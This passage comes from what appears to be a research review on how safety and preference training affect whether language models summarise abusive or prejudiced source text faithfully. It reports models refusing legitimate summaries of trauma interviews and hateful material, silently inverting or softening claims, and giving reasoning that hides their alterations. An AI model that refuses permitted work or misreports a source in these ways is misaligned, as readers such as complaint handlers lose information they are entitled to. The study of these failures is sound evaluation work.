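Zahraei and colleagues suggest that larger models have firmer views, detect conflicts more reliably and have had stronger training against harmful claims, but they didn't test these explanations separately. Size alone isn't enough to produce a larger gap. DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than Llama 3.1 70B but had a smaller overall gap (15.8 points against 26.1). Before preference training, the 70B version of Tulu-3 also had a slightly smaller gap than the 8B version.

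Zahraei and colleagues also asked models to think step by step about what the document claims before summarising it. For Llama 3.1 70B, this widened the overall gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points, although a model that has just written out a claim might be expected to find it easier to report. They conclude that reasoning makes larger, more heavily safety-trained models less faithful.

Their full results are more mixed. On safety-related documents, step-by-step reasoning widened the gap for 13 checkpoints and narrowed it for 9. Those 9 include GPT-4o (39.6 to 34.2) and the 70B Tulu-3 after DPO (63.4 to 44.0), which is both large and heavily trained.

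Claude's summaries became much less faithful, but the overall gap between accepted and rejected claims barely changed, from 32.3 to 32.1 points. Only 42.4% of summaries were faithful when the document had an accepted claim, and only 10.3% when it had a rejected one. The gap barely changed because both rates fell by a similar amount, which is a good reason to report the rates alongside it. Claude had summarised contested claims almost perfectly before, but the share of faithful summaries for those fell to about 31%.

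When Claude's written reasoning about a document with prejudiced claims could be extracted, Claude argued 96.7% of the time that the source was misinformation or otherwise untrustworthy, and gave that as a reason not to report the claim. It was right about the documents, which the researchers had made up, but the user had asked for a summary of what they said. One of Claude's summaries described its source as a fabricated text that lends credibility to an anti-Muslim stereotype, without saying what the text claimed about Muslims.

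Similar behaviour could do more harm with a real complaint. If a model called the warehouse employee's account fabricated because it seemed implausible, the personnel officer would receive a judgement about the employee's honesty that the model had no evidence for.

GPT-4o's reasoning was less informative. When the model altered a claim, its reasoning was often about the document's structure and included nothing about the change, so a reader looking for warning signs would have found none.

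Telling the models that they were helpful assistants changed the gap by 5 points or less in almost every case. DeepSeek-V3 was the exception. When it reasoned first, its faithfulness on rejected claims fell from 71.6% to 60.0% if it wasn't told this.

### Other tasks and real posts

The word "summarise" may lead models to interpret. To check this, Zahraei and colleagues gave the models the same documents with three other instructions. The first was to say what the study concluded. The second was to say whether the document supported a given claim, contradicted it or did neither. The third was to give the study's conclusion exactly as the document stated it.

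The pattern held in the first two tasks. Across the 19 downloadable checkpoints, the average gap on safety-related documents was 30.6 points when models answered a question and 33.0 points when they chose between three answers, compared with less than 1 point on contested claims. In the second task, a model that answered "contradicted" was wrong about a document it had been given. The correct answer was a single letter and a sentence of explanation, so reluctance to write something offensive can't explain the whole gap.

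Most models showed small gaps when asked to copy the conclusion. Claude's gap was 45.4 points, the largest in the study, while GPT-4o's was 9.0. Claude may have treated the request to reproduce a hateful sentence as a request to write one, though the published figures don't show how it failed.

A model's gap in one task poorly predicted its gap in another. Gemma-3 12B had a gap of 10.7 points in summaries but only 1.3 when answering the question. The small Tulu-3 model trained without safety examples had a gap of 3.8 points in summaries and 24.4 when answering the question. A small gap in summaries therefore doesn't establish that a model reports sources faithfully in general.

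All of these tests used invented documents in official language. For a more natural test, the researchers asked seven models to summarise 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in place of the versions used elsewhere. The share of unfaithful summaries ranged from 37.2% to 45.7% across the models.

Silent inversion almost disappeared, with 2 cases in 4,592 responses. Hedging became the most common failure, at 22.6% to 34.1% of summaries. Zahraei and colleagues think that models soften claims instead of reversing them because people state them less forcefully in informal posts.

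Some of that hedging may be appropriate. If a Reddit user writes that a vaccine is poisonous, "the user claims that the vaccine is poisonous" is a fair account of the post, just as "she reports" is right for the warehouse complaint. The posts also have no matching versions with accurate claims, so we can't tell whether the models would have written "claims" about those too. The true rate of misreporting could be well below 37%.

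When the models reasoned before summarising the posts, all seven wrote more faithful summaries, and average unfaithfulness fell from 40.9% to 30.5%. Reasoning made summaries of the official-looking reports less faithful, but that effect may depend on the reports' style. A confident report of a nonexistent study contains more that a model could flag as suspicious than a Reddit post does.

The posts are probably the better guide to how a model would fail on toxic text, because real abuse is usually informal too. They suggest that softening and distancing are more likely than outright reversal. But the posts are about health and averaged only 38 words, so a summary had little to leave out.

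### Summaries of text that is actually abusive

FaithConflict's documents contain prejudice but no threats or harassment. No published experiment appears to have tested whether models keep the abuse when they summarise abusive threads, hate speech or harassment complaints, so the nearest evidence comes from other tasks.

Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, used interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence in the Washington, DC area. The interviews averaged about 11,500 words and included strong language, sexual topics and graphic descriptions of injuries. In most tests, the researchers split the interviews into passages of roughly a paragraph and asked two small Llama models to list the themes in each one.

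Across 118 versions of the experiment, the models refused an average of 44% of requests. They most often cited the violence, in some replies declining to "discuss content that promotes or glorifies violence". They almost always refused passages containing the n-word, even though the men weren't using it as an insult. For some of the men, the models left out up to 65% of what they had described.

The prompts explained that the task was to understand the experiences of gun violence survivors, and many told the model to act as an anthropologist, but this context didn't prevent the refusals. These prompts are a much stronger test than isolated sentences from the web, because they stated a legitimate purpose and the speakers were the victims.

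Despite the refusals, the best runs found a match for all 11 of the main themes that human researchers had identified. This is weak evidence that little was lost, because those runs produced thousands of themes each. Zhu and colleagues counted a match whenever an automatic similarity score passed a threshold, so with that many themes some were bound to match. The main themes may still have survived the refusals, since people return to important subjects several times in an hour-long interview. But Zhu and colleagues also point out that nobody knows what further themes the refused passages contained.

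Some tools summarise a long document in pieces and then merge the results. If a model refuses to summarise a piece containing a slur or a threat, and the tool discards the refusal, the final summary will leave out the abuse. Readers would have noticed the gap if the tool had shown them the refusal, but they can't tell from the merged summary that anything is missing.

Zhu and colleagues tested models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, partly because community organisations could afford to run them. The study did not compare these models with versions that had no safety training, so some refusals could be due to small models' limited ability to tell a harmful request from a harmless one about a harmful subject, rather than to safety training.

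Similar refusals have disrupted other research on offensive text. In *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025), researchers asked a model to clean up and explain the text of hateful memes so that a classifier could detect them more easily. The model refused, citing the risk of spreading harmful stereotypes, and they had to change the prompt to ask it to keep the offensive expressions. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models sometimes refused to edit posts containing hate speech, and the researchers excluded those cases from their analysis. That was sensible for a study of political slant, but their results leave out some of the text on which a model is most likely to fail.

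Researchers who evaluate summaries may also treat toxic wording as a fault even when it appears in the source. Braun and colleagues state that summaries "must not reproduce hateful, harassing, or threatening language." That rule would penalise a summary of the warehouse complaint for quoting the death threat.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are now out of date. All three commercial-scale models that Zahraei and colleagues tested on FaithConflict have been superseded, and GPT-4o was already two years old when they queried it in May 2026. They also tried Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on the alternative tasks, but excluded both because the output was empty or unusable. They found larger gaps in larger models, which gives some reason to expect the problem to persist. But developers also change how they train models to handle sensitive material, so extrapolating further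 would be unwise.

There is a little direct evidence from GPT-5. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* had models repeat passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the time, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1. The difference comes almost entirely from refusals over passage length, which made up about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals. Without refusals over length, both models refused between 1.1% and 1.2% of the time.

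GPT-5 refused to repeat the Wikipedia article "Ethnic stereotype" because it contained derogatory stereotypes. It offered to paraphrase the article "while omitting demeaning language", and supplied a short neutral summary. The demeaning content is the subject of an article about stereotypes, so omitting it would leave little to summarise.

GPT-5 refused much more often when the material was more offensive. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), researchers asked it to judge whether combinations of images and text were hateful, and it declined 22.16% of the time. Some of the refused examples used hateful symbols to condemn or mock them. Classifying a post differs from summarising it, but both require a model to process hateful content without endorsing it.

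Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, gave models harmful texts and asked them to perform nine ordinary tasks, including summarising. They tested models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used a model without safety restrictions to write 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories, then counted how many of the nine tasks produced a harmful response for each text. The average was 0.18 tasks for Llama 3 and 3.94 for Qwen3. Even the newest models often carried on with the task.

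Chu and colleagues consider this a failure and argue that a model should stop when the material is harmful, as a professional translator would if asked to translate instructions for making weapons. The argument is persuasive for weapons, because an accurate translation would be just as dangerous as the original. It is much weaker for a harassment complaint, where the danger is that the reader won't find out what was said. Treating both as "harmful content" would therefore fail people in harassment cases.

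Their results suggest that recent models often complete such tasks instead of refusing, but don't show whether they complete them accurately. An automatic classifier labelled each response as harmful or harmless. The harmless label could cover a refusal, a summary that left out the threat, or a summary that reported the threat in neutral words, so Llama 3's very low score could reflect any mixture of the three.

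## Whether safety fine-tuning is the cause

The summaries in the previous section often misreported prejudiced claims, but most of the models that wrote them had gone through many kinds of training. To show that safety fine-tuning is the cause, researchers have to find out when in training the misreporting appears and whether it goes away without the safety examples.

Developers' training affects how toxic a model's own writing is. In 2024, *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* measured how far the developers of Gemma, Llama and Phi models had reduced toxic output. It also found that a little further training on harmless data could significantly change how toxic the output was. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini, after further training on the instruction dataset Dolly, threatened to kill a user for voting, which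 the original model had not done. These experiments concern toxic wording, so they don't show whether the same training makes summaries less faithful.

### From cautious answers to cautious summaries

In safety training, developers train a model on examples of cautious answers, then on pairs of answers in which the cautious one is marked as better. The model could then apply the same caution to text that a user has only asked it to summarise.

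There is good evidence that fine-tuning data includes examples of caution. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes the public training data for the Tulu-3 family of models. Three safety datasets supply 110,983 of the 939,344 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or about 12%. Many of these prompts are harmful requests, including attempts to trick the model into answering. Others only look harmful, and *Tulu 3* reports that these contrasting examples helped to stop the model from refusing safe requests. Safety data can therefore teach a model both when to be cautious and when caution is unnecessary.

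There is less evidence that preference pairs are the cause. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that raters who look for "harmless and helpful" answers reject faithful summaries of harmful claims, but they don't present any examples of this from the training data, so it is a hypothesis.

### What DPO does with one pair

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) would turn such a preference into a change in the model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a way to train on pairs of answers without first building a separate model to score them. Training compares the model with a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. For one prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, the loss is

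$$\ell=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_w}{q_w}-\beta\log\frac{p_l}{q_l}\right)$$

Training adjusts the model to make the average of this loss over all the pairs as small as possible.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\ell$ | The loss for one pair of answers |
| $p_w$ and $p_l$ | The probabilities that the model in training gives the preferred answer and the rejected answer to the prompt |
| $q_w$ and $q_l$ | The same two probabilities for the reference model |
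| $\beta$ | A positive number that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference |
| $\sigma$ | The logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 |
| $\log$ | The natural logarithm |

Suppose a rater compares two summaries of the complaint. The rater prefers the one that says the supervisor "spoke to her unprofessionally" and rejects the one that reports the slur and the death threat. Let $\beta$ be 0.5, and let the reference model write the softened summary with probability 0.02 and the faithful one with probability 0.04. (Real probabilities for whole sentences are far smaller, but only the ratios matter.)

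Before DPO starts, the model in training is identical to the reference. Both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.693$. Now suppose that training raises the softened summary to 0.04 and lowers the faithful one to 0.01:

$$-\log\sigma\left(0.5\log\frac{0.04}{0.02}-0.5\log\frac{0.01}{0.04}\right)=-\log\sigma(1.04)=-\log 0.739=0.303$$

In this example, the loss has more than halved. The model used to be twice as likely to produce the faithful summary as the softened one, and it is now four times as likely to produce the softened one. The pair's weight in further training also falls, from 0.5 to 0.26, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

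DPO can make summaries more faithful or less faithful, depending on which answers the raters prefer, because nothing in its formula refers to safety or to the source document. If the rater had preferred the faithful summary, the same final probabilities would give a loss of 1.34, and training would push the model back towards reporting the threat.

### What the preference data rewards

A reward model learns from comparisons like these to score individual answers, so its scores are a rough guide to what the raters preferred. Zahraei and colleagues tested the reward model that Tulu-3's developers released. For each of their 940 pairs of invented research reports, they used fixed templates to write a faithful and an unfaithful summary, and a faithful and an unfaithful answer to a question. This gave 1,880 comparisons.

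The reward model preferred the faithful answer in 78.6% of comparisons on safety-related claims and 97.4% on contested ones, and it favored that answer by an average score margin about four times as large on contested claims. Zahraei and colleagues accept that this rules out the simplest explanation, that the preferences directly reward overriding the source. They argue instead that the reward for faithfulness is weakest where models are least faithful.

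That argument looks weaker when the results are split by type of claim. The table shows the reward model's preferences alongside the summaries written by the final 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model. Some rows combine several of the published categories.

| Type of claim | Comparisons in which the reward model preferred the faithful answer | Rejected claims that Tulu-3 8B summarised faithfully |
|---|---|---|
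| Prejudice | 85.8% | 50.0% |
| Health and science falsehoods | 59.1% | 56.7% |
| Wrong general facts | 23.1% | 67.3% |
| Mathematics | 92.6% | 85.7% |
| Contested claims | 97.4% | 93.1% |

Tulu-3's summaries were least faithful on prejudice, even though the reward model scored the faithful answer higher about six times in seven there. If weak rewards caused unfaithful summaries, Tulu-3 should have done worst on wrong general facts, the only claims for which the reward model usually scored the unfaithful answer higher. The reward model seems to reward correcting a false statement more than suppressing a hateful one.

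The template answers may also be a poor guide to real training. When Zahraei and colleagues used summaries written by models, the reward model scored unfaithful summaries of safety-related documents slightly higher, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.49). They then scored summaries from eight successive points in the DPO training of OLMo-3 7B, a model from another open family. The unfaithful summaries scored higher at all eight points, and chance is unlikely to explain the differences (p ≤ 0.002 each time).

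They give more weight to the templates because these hold length and fluency constant. They think the models' unfaithful summaries scored well because they were fluent, well-structured corrections. But raters in ordinary preference training also compare answers that differ in fluency. A model could learn to correct its sources because corrections tend to be well written, even if no rater objected to a faithful report.

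### Does caution spread from requests to documents?

Most safety fine-tuning examples concern what a user asks for. For the training to affect summaries, the model has to generalize from those requests to documents that someone else wrote.

Models sometimes refuse a legitimate task because the supplied text is sensitive, which *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) treats as a distinct type of error. One of its examples is a request to translate a question about making chlorine gas at home. But that question is itself phrased as a request, so a model might think the user wants it answered. A model would be less likely to make that mistake with the warehouse complaint.

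*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) examined how DPO, a form of preference training, changes four models internally. It found that "toxic neurons", the focus of earlier explanations, account for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, and that the rest comes from shifts across the network's other neurons. Such a widespread change could plausibly affect other tasks, including summarising, but the experiments measured toxicity, which a model can reduce without leaving anything out.

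Tests on harmful documents suggest that safety fine-tuning does not consistently make models leave toxic content out of summaries. Chu and colleagues had nine models summarise texts that violated OpenAI's usage policy, and a classifier rated 40% of the summaries harmful on average, and 74% of Qwen3's. Hateful texts led to far fewer harmful responses than graphic violence did (an average of 0.9 and 4.8 out of nine tasks, respectively). Safety training therefore probably doesn't teach models to avoid everything unpleasant, since they would then have left out the violence too.

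The low figure for hate fits the idea that models are especially cautious about it. But the figure may also be low because the classifier doesn't flag faithful summaries written in neutral words, as the previous section explained.

### When the problem appears in training

Zahraei and colleagues compared saved versions of four models from successive stages of training. The table gives the FaithGap at each stage, in percentage points.

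| Model | All claims, after SFT → after DPO | Safety-related claims | Facts and mathematics | All claims, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 → 26.1 | 10.8 → 52.4 | 6.1 → 21.0 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 → 31.2 | 7.5 → 63.4 | 5.7 → 21.0 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 → 11.3 | 5.9 → 17.6 | 9.7 → 13.7 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 → 24.7 | 16.8 → 44.3 | 17.8 → 26.2 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in all four models. It changed by less than 4 points in the last stage, which rewards checkable answers.

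DPO also made the failures harder to notice. After SFT, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 faithfully reported 90.9% of rejected safety-related claims and silently reversed 6.2%. After DPO, it faithfully reported 36.3% and silently reversed 46.9%, while hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

According to these results, most of the problem comes from preference training, which covers much more than safety. In Tulu-3, the safety datasets supply about 15% of the prompts available for DPO. The rest concern general conversation, mathematics, programming and other skills. DPO also widened the gap in every model on documents about facts and mathematics, which contain nothing harmful.

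However, the gap grew more on safety-related claims than on facts and mathematics. In both OLMo-3 models, it was slightly smaller on safety-related claims after SFT but larger after DPO, so something in preference training affected these subjects more than the others.

A second analysis of OLMo-3 7B supports this. Zahraei and colleagues had the final model write 128 summaries of each document and kept the documents that had at least one faithful and one unfaithful summary. They then calculated how likely each earlier version was to write the same summaries. Every version, including the pretrained model, favoured the faithful ones overall. On safety-related documents, this preference dropped sharply at DPO and ended below its level in the pretrained model, whereas on other documents it ended above that level.

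Safety training may not be the cause of the drop, although the drop has been taken as evidence that it is. "Safety-related" here describes the subject of the document, and many kinds of DPO examples could affect how a model handles that subject. The only way to isolate the effect of the safety examples is to remove them and train the model again.

### Training a model without the safety data

Zahraei and colleagues did this with the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and Tulu-3's public data. They trained one model on the full data and another on the same data without the safety examples. They kept the learning rate and the number of training steps the same, and measured both models after SFT and again after DPO. The safety and capability scores in the table are averages over standard tests.

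| Training | Safety score | Capability score | Gap on safety-related claims | Gap on facts and mathematics | Gap on contested claims | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, full data | 88.2 | 67.4 | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| SFT, safety data removed | 49.6 | 59.5 | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| DPO, full data | 80.1 | 64.3 | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| DPO, safety data removed | 48.4 | 59.1 | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

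Removing the safety data narrowed the gap on safety-related claims by 2.2 points after SFT and 7.5 points after DPO. As a share of the gap after DPO, that is

$$\frac{40.4-32.9}{40.4}=18.6\%$$

The same calculation gives 12.9% after SFT. By this measure, safety data explains less than a fifth of the gap, even on the claims it should affect most. Zahraei and colleagues call safety training "a primary driver" of unfaithfulness on these subjects, but that description seems too strong for an effect of this size.

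The overall gap fell by only 1.6 points after DPO because changes in different categories partly cancelled out. The gap narrowed on safety-related claims, which make up 386 of the 940 pairs, and this lowered the overall gap by about 3.1 points. The gap on facts and mathematics grew by 4.2 points, which raised the overall gap by 1.1 points, and a small change on contested claims raised it by another 0.4.

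The gap on facts and mathematics grew by 4.2 points when the safety data was removed, so the data's effect on the safety-related gap could be larger than the observed 18.6% fall. Removing the data may have made the model worse at following any source it disagreed with. If this side effect alone would also have widened the safety-related gap by 4.2 points, the loss of the safety examples must have narrowed that gap by 11.7 points, or 29% of its original size, to produce the observed fall of 7.5 points. This assumes the side effect was equally strong for both kinds of claim, which nobody has tested.

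Even the higher figure leaves most of the gap unexplained. Without safety data, DPO still widened the gap on safety-related claims by 18.0 points, from 14.9 to 32.9. That is about three quarters of the 23.3-point increase with the full data. With the full data, DPO even lowered the model's safety score, from 88.2 to 80.1, while the gap more than doubled.

### How well did the experiment isolate safety data?

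The result depends on what counted as safety data. Zahraei and colleagues used the classifier described in the first section, based on Qwen-3 32B. It labelled each example by its answer, regardless of its subject, so a plain factual answer about a violent crime would count as ordinary. The researchers kept only the examples that the classifier confidently labelled as ordinary, then repeated some at random to restore the dataset to its original size.

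This filter probably removed too much. It also removed any ordinary example that the classifier was unsure about, and repeated examples teach a model less than new ones. Capability scores fell by 7.9 points after SFT and 5.2 after DPO. When Tulu-3's developers removed just their three safety datasets, the average score on the eleven other tests in *Tulu 3* fell only from 57.1 to 56.5. The two experiments used somewhat different tests, but the contrast suggests that the classifier also removed examples that taught general skills.

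Some of the 7.5-point improvement could come from the model's loss of ability rather than anything related to safety, since smaller models in the previous section tended to have smaller gaps. But the gap on facts and mathematics grew, and a loss of ability should have shrunk it.

The filter may also have left some safety training in place. Many of Tulu-3's example answers come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which had already been through safety training. A classifier can remove an answer that contains a warning, but it can't easily detect a habit of choosing milder words or leaving out an unpleasant detail. If the model learned that habit from the remaining answers, the experiment underestimates the effect of safety training.

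A released version of Tulu-3 8B with no safety examples in its SFT data provides a partial check. Its gap on safety-related claims was 8.5 points, compared with 10.8 for the standard version. The 2.3-point difference is close to the 2.2 points in the controlled experiment.

The difference was much larger when the models reasoned step by step before summarising. The version without safety data then reported 79.5% of rejected safety-related claims faithfully, compared with 61.1% for the standard version. Both were faithful on 95.1% of the accepted claims. Here, safety data would explain more than half of the gap. But when the researchers left out the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", the difference shrank from 18 points to about 7. The effect of safety data evidently depends heavily on the prompt, so 18.6% shouldn't be treated as fixed.

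The 7.5-point change could also be due to chance. It amounts to 29 of the 386 pairs, and the published results give one figure for each version, with no repeated training runs. Two training runs on identical data can produce somewhat different models, so *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* repeated its fine-tuning five times on one dataset to see how much the results varied. Similar repeats here would show whether the difference is reliable.

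### What else could explain the gap

The model may be correcting claims it takes to be false. This is probably the largest part of the explanation, since there is also a substantial gap for facts and mathematics, and it gets no smaller without safety data. But with the full data, the gap after DPO was 19.6 points larger for safety-related claims than for facts and mathematics, compared with 7.9 points larger without safety data. Safety training may therefore explain more than half of the extra gap for safety-related claims, though it explains much less of the total gap.

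This distinction matters for summaries of genuine abuse. The warehouse employee's complaint contains nothing that a model should recognise as false, so a habit of correcting falsehoods should have little effect on its summary, but caution learned from safety examples could still affect it. If so, the 7.5 to 11.7 points from the removal experiment are a better starting estimate of the harm than the full 40.4-point gap. That estimate is rough, because the invented reports contain no threats and no slurs aimed at a person.

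Preference training might also make models less faithful even when it doesn't cover safety. Raters generally prefer accurate answers, and a model that learns to give the right answer may still do so when asked to report a wrong one. The gap kept widening during DPO without safety data, which fits this explanation well. Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of DPO itself from that of the preferences it learns from, because they did not train matching models with another method. However, they narrowed the gap by rebuilding the preference pairs to favour faithful summaries, which points towards the preferences as the cause.

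A habit of politeness is harder to rule out. The classifier counted answers that were merely polite or cautious in tone as ordinary, so both versions of the model learned from them, and politeness could have contributed to the remaining gap. It can't explain the errors in mathematics, and it doesn't easily explain why models faithfully summarised most of the contested claims, some of which were offensive. Even the prejudiced claims in the invented reports are in formal language, so there is little rudeness to remove. Politeness may matter more for real abuse, since GPT-4o-mini made even inoffensive informal sentences from the web more formal when it paraphrased them.

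Some commercial services run filters outside the model that block harmful text. These can't explain the results for the 19 downloadable models, because the researchers ran those on their own computers. Filters could have contributed to some refusals by Claude or GPT-4o, which the researchers used over the internet. But a filter that only blocks text can't produce a silent inversion, in which the reader receives a complete summary.

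Such filters may also miss abuse in longer documents. Chu and colleagues found that mixing harmful text with a larger amount of harmless text lowered the detection rates of four filters by at least 25 percentage points. A single threat in a page of routine facts could therefore pass the filter. If the threat were then missing from the summary, the model itself would have left it out.

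## How to measure the loss against human-annotated text

The experiment that removed safety data from Tulu-3's training measured how models report one disputed claim per document. To find out whether safety data also makes models drop threats and slurs, researchers would need sources in which people have marked several toxic facts and several neutral ones. Research on summaries of medical records, meetings and coding sessions already provides most of the parts of such a test.

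### A direct test

The test would have five steps:

1. Annotators mark the toxic passages in a few hundred sources of several sentences each, such as complaints or discussion threads.
2. They split each source into units, which are short statements of one fact each.
3. Raters who know what the summaries are for score the importance of each unit before seeing any summaries.
4. Two versions of a model, one trained with safety data and one without, summarise every source in about the same number of words.
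5. Raters who don't know which version wrote a summary decide whether it keeps each unit and how serious it makes the toxic ones sound.

The units are much like the "key facts" that *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses to score summaries. A key fact is a short sentence with one piece of information, involving at most two or three people or things. A model can write the list of key facts, but Song and colleagues think people do it best because they know what matters in their own field.

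To make the two versions of the model, researchers could repeat the removal experiment by Zahraei and colleagues, but remove whole datasets that the developers built for safety instead of using a classifier to find cautious answers. They could then replace the removed data with new ordinary examples instead of repeats. A third version, which keeps the safety data but swaps the same number of ordinary examples for new ones, would show how much the results move when the training data changes for an unrelated reason. Each version would need several training runs.

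The raters' decisions and one automatic score give four measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Toxic recall | Toxic units that the summary keeps, divided by toxic units in the source |
| Neutral recall | The same for neutral units |
| Severity shift | How serious a toxic unit sounds in the summary minus how serious it is in the source, averaged over the units that both versions keep |
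| Surface toxicity | A classifier's score for the wording of the summary alone |

Toxic recall and neutral recall measure completeness separately for toxic and neutral units. The severity shift resembles the measure that Ferrara and colleagues used for paraphrases, except that raters judge the act the summary reports, not its wording. "He threatened to kill her" is politely worded but reports a very serious act, so using it to summarize a death threat gives a shift of zero.

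The main result is a difference in differences. If $T$ is toxic recall, $N$ is neutral recall, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the versions with and without safety data, then

$$D=(T_1-T_0)-(N_1-N_0)$$

A negative $D$ means that safety data reduces toxic recall by more than it reduces neutral recall.

### A worked example

Suppose the warehouse complaint also mentions that the supervisor said people from the employee's country can't count. It then has four toxic units and six neutral ones. The version without safety data writes:

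> On the late shift on 4 March, after an employee's stock count came out forty boxes short, a supervisor insulted her in front of two drivers, called her an ethnic slur and threatened to kill her. She asks to move to the day team.

The safety-tuned version writes:

> On the late shift on 4 March, an employee's stock count came out forty boxes short, and her supervisor spoke rudely to her in front of two drivers. She said she would report him, and she asks to move to the day team.

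Both summaries are a little over 40 words long. The table shows what each one keeps, with an importance score from 1 to 3 for each unit.

| Unit | Kind | Importance | Without safety data | Safety-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He threatened to kill her | Toxic | 3 | Kept | Missing |
| He called her an ethnic slur | Toxic | 3 | Kept | Missing |
| He called her a useless idiot | Toxic | 2 | Kept | Kept, but milder |
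| He said people from her country can't count | Toxic | 2 | Missing | Missing |
| She asks to move to the day team | Neutral | 3 | Kept | Kept |
| The count was forty boxes short | Neutral | 2 | Kept | Kept |
| Two drivers were present | Neutral | 2 | Kept | Kept |
| She said she would report him | Neutral | 2 | Missing | Kept |
| It was the late shift on 4 March | Neutral | 1 | Kept | Kept |
| She finished at ten | Neutral | 1 | Missing | Missing |

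Toxic recall falls from 3/4 to 1/4, while neutral recall rises from 4/6 to 5/6:

$$D=(0.25-0.75)-(0.83-0.67)=-0.67$$

Splitting the units by kind shows that the safety-tuned model's summary dropped the slur and the death threat and used some of the space to say that she would report him. Ordinary completeness falls only from 7 in 10 units to 6 in 10, which looks like a slightly worse summary.

That exchange also makes $D$ larger. At a fixed length, leaving out toxic units makes room for neutral ones, so neutral recall can rise just because toxic recall fell. The loss of toxic content itself is 0.50, and researchers should report that figure next to $D$.

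If we weight each unit by its importance score, toxic recall falls from 8/10 to 2/10 after safety tuning and neutral recall rises from 8/11 to 10/11, so $D$ becomes −0.78. The gap is wider than without weights because the safety-tuned version dropped the two most serious facts. A model that dropped only mild insults would show a smaller loss with weights than without.

The insult is the only toxic unit that both versions keep, so only its severity can be compared between them. On a scale where 1 is rudeness, 2 is an insult and 3 is a slur or a threat of violence, "insulted" keeps it at 2, a severity shift of 0, and "spoke rudely" lowers it to 1, a shift of −1. Averaging over every unit that each version keeps would be misleading, because a model that dropped all the threats would be left with mild units whose scores can fall only slightly.

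### Results that would support or refute the hypothesis

Over a few hundred sources, the safety-tuned version could differ from the other version in several ways.

| Change with safety data | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Toxic recall falls and neutral recall holds or rises | Selective omission, which supports the hypothesis |
| Toxic recall holds but toxic units sound milder | Softening, which also supports it |
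| Surface toxicity falls, while toxic recall and severity hold | The model reports abuse in clean words, which refutes it |
| Toxic and neutral recall fall equally | The model writes worse summaries in general |
| Nothing changes, including surface toxicity | The two versions may be too alike for a useful test |

If the versions trained with and without safety data both leave out most of the abuse, the cause lies elsewhere in their training. Readers would miss just as much information, but removing the safety data would not restore it.

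A small or uncertain $D$ would not refute the hypothesis by itself. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, say 5 percentage points of toxic recall. They should conclude that any loss is unimportant only if the margin of error rules out a larger loss than that.

Because both versions summarise the same sources, the analysis can ignore units that both keep or both drop. Zahraei and colleagues compared matched documents in this way using McNemar's test. For their model with the smallest gap, only the accepted claim's summary was faithful in 70 pairs and only the rejected claim's in 35, which gives

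$$\chi^2=\frac{(|70-35|-1)^2}{70+35}=11.0$$

Chance alone would produce a value that large about once in 1,100 experiments. In the proposed test, one count would be the toxic units that only the first version keeps, and the other would be those that only the second keeps. But units from one complaint aren't independent, since a model that avoids the slur will probably avoid the threat too. Treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is, so the margin of error should come from resampling whole sources.

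### Why entailment checks and toxicity scores miss the loss

Many automatic checks of summaries test for entailment, or whether the source supports each sentence. Song and colleagues point out that these checks assess only faithfulness. The safety-tuned summary would pass even though it softens the insult, because calling an employee a useless idiot is speaking rudely to her.

The easiest way for a summary to get a good score from a toxicity classifier is to leave out the abuse. The classifier may also penalise a summary that reports the abuse accurately. Gligorić and colleagues cite earlier work that recognised comments that only mention toxic phrases as a source of false alarms, such as a comment quoting an offensive post that the writer said he had deleted.

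The best-known classifier, Google's free Perspective API, will stop working after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Many researchers use it to score toxicity. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, will not help users move to another tool.

Perspective would be a doubtful choice for this test even if it stayed open. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) tried it on 982 social media posts and machine-written texts, 47% of which people had labelled toxic. It classified 50% of the texts correctly, no better than chance. It caught 77% of the toxic texts, but its other scores imply that it also flagged about three quarters of the harmless ones. RoBERTa, a small language model that the researchers trained on their own labels, was right 79% of the time, though the comparison favours it because it learned from the same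 annotators whose labels it had to predict.

Atil and colleagues also mention that Perspective's operators sometimes updated it without notice, so older and newer scores may not be comparable. A classifier that researchers can download and keep would avoid both problems, but its score should still never count as a measure of quality.

### Asking about each fact

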